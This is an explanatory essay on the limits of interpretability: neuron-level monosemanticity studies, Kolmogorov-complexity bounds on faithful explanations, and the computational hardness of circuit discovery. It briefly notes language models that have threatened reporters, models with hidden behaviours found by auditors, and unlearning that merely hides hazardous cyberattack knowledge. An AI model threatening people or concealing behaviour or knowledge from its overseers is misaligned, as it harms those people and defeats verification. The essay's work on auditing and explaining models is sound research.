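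Cammarata tested this on new versions of InceptionV1. The last layer of the original was the hardest to read, with almost no neurons that anyone could interpret. He kept the size and training data the same but used architectural improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. By his assessment, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were then easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons caused the mixtures, the smaller versions should have had more mixtures. Instead, he found that their neurons represented broader categories. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each kind.

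This is strong evidence about InceptionV1, because the problem went away without extra neurons, so a shortage of neurons can't explain it. He also reexamined the 2020 paper's main example of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to be spread across a set of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. He now says no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other example. But people had used superposition mainly to explain language models, which have to represent far more concepts than a network that classifies photographs.

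### Why 1.7% and 90% measure different things

For language models, Cammarata relies mostly on AI-assisted audits. A neuron in a recent model can have positive or negative activity, and he counts these two directions, or poles, separately. In Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. Press reports contrasted these figures with the 1.7% of neurons interpreted in 2023 by an OpenAI project that Cammarata started.

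That project studied GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons. GPT-4 was given passages that activated a neuron and wrote a short description of the neuron. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example "this neuron activates for military related words". GPT-4 then predicted from the description alone how active the neuron would be on each token of other passages, and the researchers compared its predictions with the real activity.

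The 1.7% were the 5,203 neurons that scored above 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. A score of 0.7 means the predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the neuron's activity. This score was the project's most generous measure, because it included the passages that activated the neuron most. On randomly chosen passages alone, only 0.2% of neurons scored above 0.7.

A neuron with one clear job could easily fail this test, because GPT-4 might describe it badly, or describe it well and still predict its activity badly. The 90% estimate uses an easier test, which is whether the things that activate a pole belong together. A neuron for V shapes would count as having one main job even if nobody could predict how strongly it would respond to a given picture.

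Counting poles also raises the figure. If a neuron has positive activity on legal terms and negative activity on bird names, each of its two poles responds to one kind of thing, but the neuron as a whole responds to two unrelated things.

Cammarata has also gone back to GPT-2 XL, which removes the difference between the models.

| Study | Model and sample | What counted as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
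| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, all 307,200 neurons | A written description predicted the neuron's activity with a score above 0.7 | 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL, 500 random neurons | The neuron has one main meaning | About 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, neuron poles | The pole has one main job, often with related offshoots | About 90% |

A random sample of 500 has a margin of error of only about four percentage points, so sampling error can't explain the rise from 1.7% to 70%. Better tools and a looser standard must each explain some of it. AI agents can now run experiments on a neuron, whereas GPT-4 in 2023 looked at a few passages. Nobody has published the share of neurons that today's tools could explain well enough to pass the 2023 test, which would show how much of the rise comes from each cause.

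Cammarata warns against relying too much on a single number, which he included because early readers felt lost without one. How many subjects a neuron appears to have depends largely on how weak a response must be before a researcher ignores it. One neuron, for example, responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and the technology of the period. Tools can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is. The one Cammarata used found some "unrelated jobs" for this neuron because it looked only at earlier text, when the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". In small samples that he examined more closely, the strong responses of about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

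### Checks on the essay

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's technical companion, came out on 10 November. Cammarata and the other authors all work at Goodfire, so it isn't an independent replication, but it does replace some personal judgements with measurements. It covers Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model, which divides most of its neurons into groups and uses a router to send each token to only a few groups.

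Tigges and colleagues first switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activity in the chosen groups on every pass. The model's error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%, so its predictions depend mostly on a small share of strong responses. They then traced which earlier parts of the model drive each neuron and which later parts use its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the others. They write that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, meaning that they have several distinct roles.

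They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested these in several ways. In one test, a language model used the descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. But even an imprecise description can pass this test. For example, if a neuron for Colorado were described as responding to all American states, that description would usually be enough to tell a passage about Colorado from a random one.

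In another test, closer to the one from 2023, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, replaced its strong responses with responses simulated from the description, and undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo. Agents could also use a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be unlikely if the description were badly wrong.

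The result about weak activity came from one model, so inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models. The method was to allow the same 2.9% rise in error and count how many neurons each model needed per token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. Figures for four families of models without a router are:

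| Family | Sizes, in weights | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Even the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues tested looks less sparse if the count includes a group of neurons they left alone, which is active for every token. Their rule then keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

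These numbers are compatible with the claim that most neurons have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test in a separate labelling study. But even if the claim is right, the list of labelled neurons for a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model would fill more than 5,700 pages, at 50 neurons to a page.

Cammarata also has some support from outside Goodfire, although it relies on a different measure. Most studies examine what activates a neuron, but *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron contributes when it is active. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, one neuron adds "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron is polysemantic when judged by its inputs but has a single function when judged by its output.

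In the cases the researchers sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, as supporters of superposition would expect. But most of these neurons stood for concepts related to the fact, so a reader could still make sense of them.

### Labelled neurons in combination

Neel Nanda, who worked out how the small transformer adds and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that he thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Cammarata thinks little depends on what counts as one thing, and that the important question is why things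 share a neuron. That is a reasonable defence of recursive generalization, but the 90% figure depends directly on what counts as one thing.

Nanda also objects that even if every label were right, neurons with harmless labels could be harmful in combination. In his deliberately absurd example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, and a behaviour may depend on hundreds of neurons at once.

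Researchers can say which circle each unit in the addition networks belongs to, but they still disagree about whether the networks use the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. Labeling the units hasn't been enough to identify the algorithm in a network with one layer and one task, so it is unlikely to be enough in a language model.

Cammarata doesn't claim that they are. He now thinks of a neuron less as a noun, such as "car", and more as a gate that lets some information through and blocks the rest, so its connections are part of its meaning. He expects the work to get easier as it progresses, as with a crossword, because each neuron researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing. In his experience, larger models also help because their neurons are more specialised and easier to recognise. He calls it highly speculative that this might be most of what interpretability needs.

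Safety work also depends on the neurons that nobody has read. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so the 2% to 4% that Cammarata doesn't yet understand would be 66,000 to 131,000 poles. These may not matter to someone studying how the model usually recognises French, but a developer who needs to be sure that no prompt will make it reveal a password can't ignore them.

Individual neurons are already useful for less demanding jobs. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had gone through further training.

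Shone and Dunlap also examined models after "unlearning", training meant to remove hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Someone who looked only at the models' lower scores on cybersecurity questions could have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

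## How short can a faithful explanation be?

A list of labelled neurons for a single token can fill thousands of pages, which nobody would read. Better tools can shorten it only if a shorter accurate description exists. A faster computer might find that description sooner, and a larger disk can store a longer one, but neither reduces the minimum length of an accurate description.

The standard measure of this minimum is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Suppose one string consists of "01" written a million times, and another records two million coin tosses as 0s and 1s. Both are two million bits long. A one-line program of fewer than 70 characters, or about 450 bits, can print the first. The second almost certainly has no program much shorter than one that contains the whole string. A string with no obvious pattern can still have a short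 program, as the first million digits of π do.

The choice of programming language makes little difference, because anyone can run a program from one language in another by adding an interpreter of fixed length. A more serious problem is that no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, a slightly longer program could use it to search for the first string with a complexity above a million bits, and print it. That would be a contradiction, because no short program can print a string that complex. Finding a short program for a string shows that the string is simple, but people generally can't prove that a particular string is very complex.

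### Most functions have no short description

A truth table with ten inputs has 1,024 rows, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible tables. Only 2¹⁰⁰¹ − 1 programs are 1,000 bits or shorter, and each describes at most one table. Fewer than one table in eight million therefore has a description at least 24 bits shorter than the table.

Most functions with large inputs can't be explained, because even their shortest descriptions are too long to store. For example, there are about 10²³⁶ black-and-white images with 784 pixels, and a typical rule for sorting them into two classes would take about 10²³⁶ bits to write down. A network with 7 billion 8-bit weights takes 56 billion bits, and any network that fits on a disk is a rare exception among functions. It is still an open question whether such a network's behaviour has a description much shorter than its file.

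A faithful explanation can sometimes be much shorter than a list of weights or a table of answers. The weights of the threshold unit with 100 inputs take about 5,000 bits to write out, but one sentence about binary numbers describes the unit completely. A random table of answers for the 12,769 sums that the small transformers learned would take about 87,000 bits, while "Add the numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113" takes about 400.

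*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives a general reason to expect some structure of this kind. Training data contain regularities from the world, such as the law that governs a pendulum. A network does well on new inputs to the extent that it has learned these regularities, and regularities make a shorter description possible. By contrast, a network that has memorised random labels for 50,000 pictures in ten classes contains about 166,000 bits of labels that no complete description can leave out. Good results on new inputs are therefore evidence of compressible structure, but they don't show how much of a network is structure and how much is memorised detail.

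A very short description may also explain nothing. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 by playing against itself, starting from random weights. If every step of training is repeatable, the training program, the rules of Go and the starting value of the random-number generator determine every weight. The Kolmogorov complexity of such a network can't be much greater than the length of that program, but the program doesn't explain why the network rates one move above another. Getting the weights from this description requires repeating the whole training, and Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the simpler example of a zip file, which is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand.

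### What a simpler explanation gets wrong

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) treats an explanation as a simpler function g that stands in for the model f. With K for Kolmogorov complexity, Rao's Complexity Gap Theorem is:

If K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x.

The constant c depends only on the programming language. The proof is that if g and f agreed on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so f couldn't be more complex than g.

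The theorem is hard to dispute because it follows directly from the definition, but it establishes very little. The one input that g gets wrong might be gibberish that nobody will ever type. The theorem also compares the explanation's length with K(f), which nobody knows, rather than with the size of the file, so it doesn't rule out a perfect ten-page explanation of a network with 7 billion weights.

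Accepting some errors can shorten an explanation considerably. Even for a large random truth table, a description that may be wrong in a quarter of the rows needs only about 19% as many bits as the table. Descriptions of functions with more structure can be much shorter still. The short proofs about small transformers were likewise less accurate than the longer ones.

An explanation can also be short because it covers only inputs close to a particular one. Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants, and the score changes by at most two points for every $1,000 of income when nothing else changes. If one applicant scores 60, then "the score is about 60" is accurate to within one point for anyone whose income is within $500 of that applicant's and whose other inputs are the same. Covering the whole range of d inputs this way, at ten steps per input, takes a list of 10ᵈ scores, like the grids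 for the universal approximation theorem. Rao points out that real data often occupy only a small part of the possible range. If 1,000 measurements stay close to a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent drops from 1,000 to 10, but the list still has ten billion entries, too many for anyone to read.

Rao concludes that regulators can't have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error all at once. For example, Rao suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, may conflict with the demand for accuracy. But Rao measures error by the worst case, so a single odd input is enough to make an explanation fail. The argument doesn't apply to a rule that requires an explanation of one decision, or an explanation that is right 99.9% of the time. Rao proposes setting a permitted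 error for each kind of use, with stricter limits where the risk is higher.

### How long must the explanation of one answer be?

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved a limit that also takes into account how good the model is. They measure this by log loss, −log₂ Q(y|x), where Q(y|x) is the probability the model gives to the correct answer y after the prompt x. A probability of 1/8 gives a log loss of 3 bits, and certainty gives 0. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to compute the model's probability for every possible answer, as precisely as anyone likes. Their inequality is:

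−log₂ Q(y|x) + L·|e| + 2 log₂(L·|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

The explanation e has |e| characters of at most L bits each, with L = 7 for ASCII, the basic English character set. C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces the answer from the prompt, and the constant c is the same for all models, prompts and answers. In words, the log loss plus the length of the explanation, with a small correction, is at least the complexity of the answer, apart from a constant.

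The proof turns the explanation into a program that prints the answer. The explanation is enough to compute the model's probabilities, and a standard coding method uses them to give each possible answer a label, with about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits for the answer y. The explanation, the label and a fixed decoder together form a program that produces y, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest such program. The logarithmic correction comes from the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

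For example, an answer might have a complexity of 14,000 bits and a log loss of 4,000 bits. Leaving constants aside, a completely faithful explanation has to supply the other 10,000 bits, minus a correction of about 27. At 7 bits per character, that takes about 1,400 characters, which is less than a page.

Those 10,000 bits are information that the model contains and a short program doesn't. If the answer were a record of 14,000 coin tosses, the best possible model would give every sequence the same probability. Its log loss would be 14,000 bits, and "all sequences are equally likely" would be a complete explanation. Suzuki and Wang construct the opposite case, a task whose one fixed answer has no pattern. A model that gives this answer probability 1 has a log loss of zero, so its explanation has to contain essentially the whole answer.

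They conclude that a complex task, good performance, an understandable explanation and complete faithfulness can't all be achieved at once. Since most applications need the first three, they recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter. They also want AI governance to assume that explanations will always be incomplete. To show why length matters, they estimate that a person reading day and night takes in about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the 56 billion bits of a small language model would take 14 years. A long text can be easy to follow if it is repetitive, but it could then be replaced by a short text with the same content, and the inequality rules out that short text too.

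The inequality is much weaker than this conclusion. A program can always produce an answer by containing its full text, so an answer's complexity can't exceed its length by more than a constant. An answer with a complexity of 14,000 bits has at least about 2,000 ASCII characters, so in the example the explanation can be shorter than the answer. However large the model is, the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the answer, which takes far less than 14 years to read. For a one-word answer such as "refused", the required length is close to zero.

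This matters for governance because many people who want an explanation want it for one decision. A bank can't use the inequality to excuse not explaining why its model refused a loan. The inequality gives only a minimum length, so it doesn't show that a completely faithful explanation would be unreadable, though that may be true. Most applicants also don't need complete faithfulness, which includes the exact probability of every answer the model didn't give.

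Suzuki and Wang's conclusion is more convincing for an explanation of a whole model. They note that such an explanation must be at least as long as the explanation for any single prompt, apart from a constant. Their theorem gives a much higher minimum if we treat a large set of prompts as one long prompt and the answers as one long answer. If a million answers each depend on 10,000 bits of facts that the others don't use, an explanation that covers them all needs about 10 billion bits, or 700,000 pages of 2,000 characters. Most of those pages would list separate facts of the kind Lillicrap and Kording describe, but the method for using them might still fit on a few pages.

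People who want to know a model's method usually need more than its output probabilities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for an explanation to match the model's internal activity at each layer. Suzuki and Wang's theorem can cover this too, if the internal values count as part of the answer. That answer may contain millions of numbers, so the shortest faithful explanation can be far longer than the visible text. But an explanation that must reproduce every number exactly must also reproduce irregularities that don't affect what the model does.

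There is also no way to measure the complexity of the tasks that language models perform, as Suzuki and Wang acknowledge. They hypothesize that no short program will ever write good text. Their evidence is that programs wrote poor text until large language models arrived. They recommend explanations that are only partly faithful, but leave them to future work.

### Reasons to expect understandable explanations

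These limits leave room for a short account of what matters in a model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hope for such an account the principle of explanatory optimism. Its strong form holds that people can understand everything that is important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some class of complexity, and its weak form holds that they can understand most of it. The principle would fail if models relied heavily on "alien concepts", which people couldn't grasp even with good explanations, plenty of time and memory aids.

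The principle covers only what is important, so it is compatible with the Complexity Gap Theorem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that what counts as important depends on the purpose, since guaranteeing that a model is safe requires a more precise explanation than roughly steering it does. They think interpretability can't succeed unless at least the weak form of the principle is true, but they give no argument that it is. They also leave open which intelligences belong to the class and how to measure "most".

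One proposal is that some minds might be able to understand any other mind in their class, just as one computer can imitate any other. But imitation is easier than understanding, since Searle in his Chinese room could imitate a language model without learning how it works.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more historical argument in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book about the dangers of superhuman AI. In the section *Is intelligence understandable in principle?*, they answer "Probably". Before biochemistry, people could have doubted that anyone would ever understand what animates living things, but there turned out to be plenty to understand. They also argue that AI systems work too consistently, in too many areas, for their success to be luck, so there must be reasons for it. They acknowledge that nobody knows exactly why language models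 make the chess moves they do or have occasionally threatened reporters.

Consistent success is good evidence that there are reasons for it, but not that those reasons are short. There is a reason for the position of every stone in Wolfram's wall, but the full explanation is as long as a list of the stones. The history of science is encouraging, but people found many of its regularities because those regularities were simple enough to find.

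The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a related principle, that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, a deep theory of certain functions explains why e raised to the power π√163 is less than a trillionth away from a whole number. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) restates the principle for circuits, saying that if a circuit does something surprising, a short deductive argument explains why.

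In February 2025 the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned this into an exact conjecture about reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. Each circuit takes and returns 3n bits. The surprising property is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros.

With n = 10, a little over a million inputs (2²⁰) end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should do so. The chance that none does is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. But a circuit can easily have the property for a reason. For example, if it flips the last bit and leaves the others alone, every input that ends in 0 gives an output that ends in 1.

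The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that receives a circuit and a piece of advice, and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with the property, some advice makes the program accept, and the length of this advice is at most polynomial in the size of the circuit.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes it accept.

The advice serves as the reason. Without the second condition, a program that accepted every circuit would pass. The advice doesn't have to be a proof, because the program may wrongly accept a few circuits that lack the property. This allowance makes the conjecture more plausible, since most complexity theorists doubt that every circuit with the property has a short proof.

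Some unlikely events happen by chance and need no further explanation. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center gives the example of 1,024 possibilities, each of which takes 10 bits to specify and should occur 1% of the time. About ten of them should occur by luck. The principle applies only when such coincidences are much more common than that. Hilton also says that the conjecture would have to be abandoned if random reversible circuits often had the property, though he considers this very unlikely.

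A developer's hope that no prompt will make her model reveal a password has the same form as the property, since both are claims that no input of one kind gives an output of another. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* describes the conjecture as one that the Center's approach to explaining neural networks might need. But trained networks aren't random reversible circuits, and "polynomial" allows very long advice. If its length could be the square of the circuit's size, a model of 56 billion bits might need more than 10²¹ bits of advice. The conjecture is about reasons that a computer can check, which a person might never be able to read.

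An argument might also explain a fact without proving it. To estimate how many pairs of primes differ by 2, mathematicians treat the two numbers' chances of being prime as nearly independent, which predicts infinitely many pairs. According to *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), if there are infinitely many, this argument probably explains why. Checking a random sample of numbers could also give a good estimate, but it wouldn't show why the estimate is right.

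The same work discusses obfuscators, programs that rewrite circuits so thoroughly that if two circuits behave the same way, nobody can feasibly tell their rewritten versions apart. The original circuit and a record of the rewriting would explain where the new circuit came from and what it does. But someone who has only the rewritten version may have no practical way to find that explanation, even if it is short.

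## How much computation does it take to find an explanation?

Even if a network has a short explanation, somebody still has to find it. The most obvious method is to test every possible circuit, meaning every subset of the network's units. A network of only 300 units has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ subsets, and a computer that tested a billion billion of them per second would need about 6 × 10⁶⁴ years.

A search can be fast even when there are a huge number of possibilities. There are more than 10⁷⁰⁰ ways to connect 300 towns with 299 cables, but a simple rule finds the one that uses the least cable: keep adding the shortest cable that joins two towns not yet connected, directly or through other towns. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, can help determine whether there is a similar shortcut for finding explanations.

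### Easy and hard problems

Complexity theorists usually call a method fast if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n. If n is 300, a method that takes n³ steps takes 27 million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps takes about 2 × 10⁹⁰. They usually judge a method by its worst case, the input of a given size on which it takes longest. A method that is quick for almost every network but very slow for a few therefore counts as slow.

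The class P contains the problems that a fast method can solve, and NP contains those for which a fast method can check a proposed solution. One problem in NP is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of 0s and 1s for the variables makes a formula such as (x OR y OR NOT z) AND (NOT x OR z OR w) equal 1. Checking one choice is easy, but n variables have 2ⁿ choices. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is itself in NP, such as 3-SAT, is called NP-complete. Nobody has found a fast method for an NP-complete problem or proved that none exists, so whether P equals NP remains unknown.

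For some problems, even checking a solution is hard. A small circuit meant to match a network on every possible input might agree with it on a trillion inputs and fail on the next. The question is whether some circuit (X) works for every input (Y). The class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP, contains problems of this form. Another class, #P, contains problems of counting solutions.

A problem can also be hard only when one particular feature is large. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, illustrates this with two problems about graphs, which we can restate for a party with 300 guests. In Vertex Cover, the task is to choose k guests so that every pair of acquaintances includes at least one of them. A computer can take any pair of acquaintances in which neither guest has been chosen and try choosing each one in turn. After k choices, it has at most 2ᵏ cases to examine, or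 about a million when k is 20. Adding guests to the party makes each case slower to check but doesn't raise this maximum. Theorists call such problems fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT.

In Clique, the task is to find k guests who all know each other. The party has 330 million groups of four and more than 10³⁰ groups of 20, and the number of groups of that size grows very quickly with the size of the party. The method for Vertex Cover confines the steep growth to k, but most theorists believe that no method for Clique can do this. They write this assumption as FPT ≠ W[1], where W[1] is a class of problems that includes Clique.

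### The search for small circuits

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows how hard it is to find various kinds of circuit in a neural network. It covers networks made only of layers of simple units, and transformers also contain such layers.

A sufficient circuit is a set of units that reproduces the network's output with all other units removed. The whole network is itself sufficient, so researchers look for small circuits. A necessary circuit is a set that shares at least one unit with every sufficient circuit, so removing the set breaks the behaviour even if the network can compute the same answer in several ways. A quasi-minimal circuit is a sufficient circuit with at least one known unit whose removal changes the circuit's output. Many of its other units may be superfluous.

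| Task | For given inputs | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit below a certain size | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find a few units whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a few units that produce a target output when activity is copied into them | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a necessary circuit below a certain size | NP-hard | NP-hard |
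| Count the sufficient circuits below a certain size | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | Fast | Open |
| Find units that respond to one list of inputs but not to another | Fast | Open |

The proof for sufficient circuits turns Clique into a question about a network. One input unit switches on a unit for each guest. Each pair of acquaintances also has a unit, which switches on if both guests' units are on. For groups of four, the output unit switches on if at least six pair units are on. Four guests who all know each other form six pairs, so a circuit with their four units, the six pair units, the input and the output has 12 units. Any other six pairs involve at least five guests, so a circuit that uses them needs at least 13 units. The network therefore has a sufficient circuit of 12 units exactly when four guests at the party all know each other. The same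 construction works for groups of any size, so a fast method for finding small circuits would also solve Clique quickly, and Clique is NP-hard.

But a paragraph is enough to explain what every unit in this network does, and only the smallest circuit is hard to find. The theorem is about one kind of explanation, and a network that is hard to explain in that way can still be easy to explain in another.

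The party network has only four layers, including the input and output, so making networks shallow doesn't remove the difficulty. Adolfi and colleagues show that the problem also stays hard, assuming FPT ≠ W[1], when the numbers of inputs and outputs, the sizes of the weights and the size of the desired circuit are all small. The number of units to choose from remains large.

Accepting a circuit slightly larger than the smallest one doesn't help much. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest, or get as close as we like in percentage terms. The same applies to fast methods that use randomness or fail on a small number of networks. These results only cover errors in the circuit's size. Researchers often accept a circuit whose output is only roughly right, and Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether that makes the search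 easier.

Quasi-minimal circuits are much easier to find. A computer can put the units in any order, remove the first half and check whether the output changes. If it doesn't, the computer removes more units, and if it does, it puts some back. It halves the range each time until it finds a point where removing one more unit changes the output. This takes about nine checks for 300 units, and would take about 21 for the 1.6 million neurons of Qwen3-32B. But the circuit may include almost the entire network.

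A widely used automated method removes one component at a time and leaves it out if the behaviour hardly changes. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this method is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find the smallest ones. That would explain why its results are sometimes useful but vary a lot and often include units that don't matter. Another manageable task is to check whether a behaviour survives removing any combination of units from a short list. A list of 20 units has only about a million combinations.

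### Given inputs and all inputs

A circuit can be faithful on every input that researchers test and still fail to match the network on others. The three-unit XOR network has an OR unit and a NAND unit that feed an AND unit. If we remove the NAND unit, so that it always contributes 0, the AND unit never reaches its threshold and the output is always 0, which is correct for 00 and 11. Someone who tested only those two inputs would conclude that the OR and AND units are a sufficient circuit, but their output is wrong for 01 and 10.

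The search for a circuit that works on a given set of inputs is in NP, because a computer can check a proposed circuit by running it on each input. A program can therefore translate the search into a formula and use existing 3-SAT solvers, which often work well in practice. If the circuit must work on all possible inputs, a direct check for a network with 100 binary inputs takes 2¹⁰⁰ runs. This version of the search is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so it has no fast translation into 3-SAT unless Σ₂ᵖ and NP are the same class, which most theorists doubt.

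Adolfi and colleagues think this difference partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit passes tests on one set of inputs and fails on another. The difference also matters to the developer who wants to know whether any prompt will make her model reveal a password. A small circuit that is faithful on 10,000 prompts may describe how the model handles those prompts but omit the computation that makes it reveal the password when given an unusual one.

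In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) require a circuit to agree with the network, within a set tolerance, on every input in a continuous region, such as all the pictures that differ from a given picture by at most a small amount in each pixel. To check this, they connect the network and the circuit to a shared input and use a verifier, a program that proves statements about networks, to show that the two outputs can't differ by more than the tolerance. They also use the verifier to test whether the circuit still works when the units outside it take any values they could have for inputs in the region.

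In experiments on standard image-recognition networks, circuits found by ordinary sampling methods stopped being faithful after tiny changes to the input, while the new method found circuits proven to stay faithful throughout the region. The proof doesn't cover pictures outside the region, so it wouldn't answer the developer's question about all prompts.

Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four meanings of "minimal", using a toy network that combines six parts with XOR. Part 1 gives y, parts 2 and 3 both give x, parts 4 and 5 both give x XOR y, and part 6 always gives 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network's output is y.

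| Kind of circuit | Example | Is every part needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Parts 1 to 5 | Removing part 1 breaks it, but other parts may be unnecessary |
| Locally minimal | Parts 1, 2 and 3 | Removing any one part breaks it, but removing 2 and 3 together doesn't |
| Subset-minimal | Parts 2 and 4 | No smaller circuit exists within it, but one exists elsewhere |
| Cardinally minimal | Part 1 | No smaller circuit exists anywhere in the network |

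Stronger guarantees about a circuit take more computation. For a network with 300 components, the halving method finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about nine checks, while finding a locally minimal one by repeatedly trying to remove each component can take about 45,000. For 1.6 million neurons, finding a locally minimal circuit this way can take more than a trillion checks. Each check requires a proof about the network, and producing such proofs is NP-hard in the worst case for common kinds of network.

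### Which inputs decided the output?

Someone refused a loan probably cares less about the units in the bank's model than about which parts of the model's input led to the refusal. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019), Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues studied this question for logic circuits, which they treat as special cases of neural networks.

One of their circuits computes (x AND y) OR NOT z. If all three inputs are 1, the output is 1. To find out which inputs matter, we can hold some of them at 1 and choose the others at random. With x and y fixed, the output is always 1. With only x fixed, it is 1 in 75% of cases, and with only z fixed, in 25%. If 75% certainty is enough, x alone explains the output, but 90% certainty requires both x and y.

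Finding the smallest such set is NPᴾᴾ-complete for any required certainty from 50% up to, but not including, 100%. This class is even harder than NP because a method has to choose among many sets of inputs, and computing the exact probability for even one set can be hard. In practice, random sampling can estimate the probability well enough unless it is very close to the required certainty, but Wäldchen and colleagues prove that choosing a set remains hard even with such estimates. Listing all d inputs gives a set at most d times as large as necessary. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee a much better result, such as a set at most d^0.9 times as large as necessary.

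In 2020, Barceló and colleagues showed that finding the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a model's answer is NP-hard even for a decision tree, which people can follow one question at a time. The same task is easy for a single threshold unit, because its largest weighted contributions matter most. Adolfi and colleagues later proved that the task is NP-hard for neural networks, even those with only one layer between input and output.

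### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness rules out fast methods only if P and NP are different, and even then it doesn't show that the time must grow exponentially. To conclude that it must, theorists often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. ETH is the conjecture that, for some constant c > 0, every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on the hardest formulas with n variables.

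In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the number of steps is now at most 2 to the power of about n log log n / √(log n), times a polynomial factor. This exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. With base-2 logarithms and without the unknown constant factor, it is about 967,000 for a million variables and at least 300 for 300 variables. Impagliazzo said in AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that he expected no immediate consequences for almost everyone.

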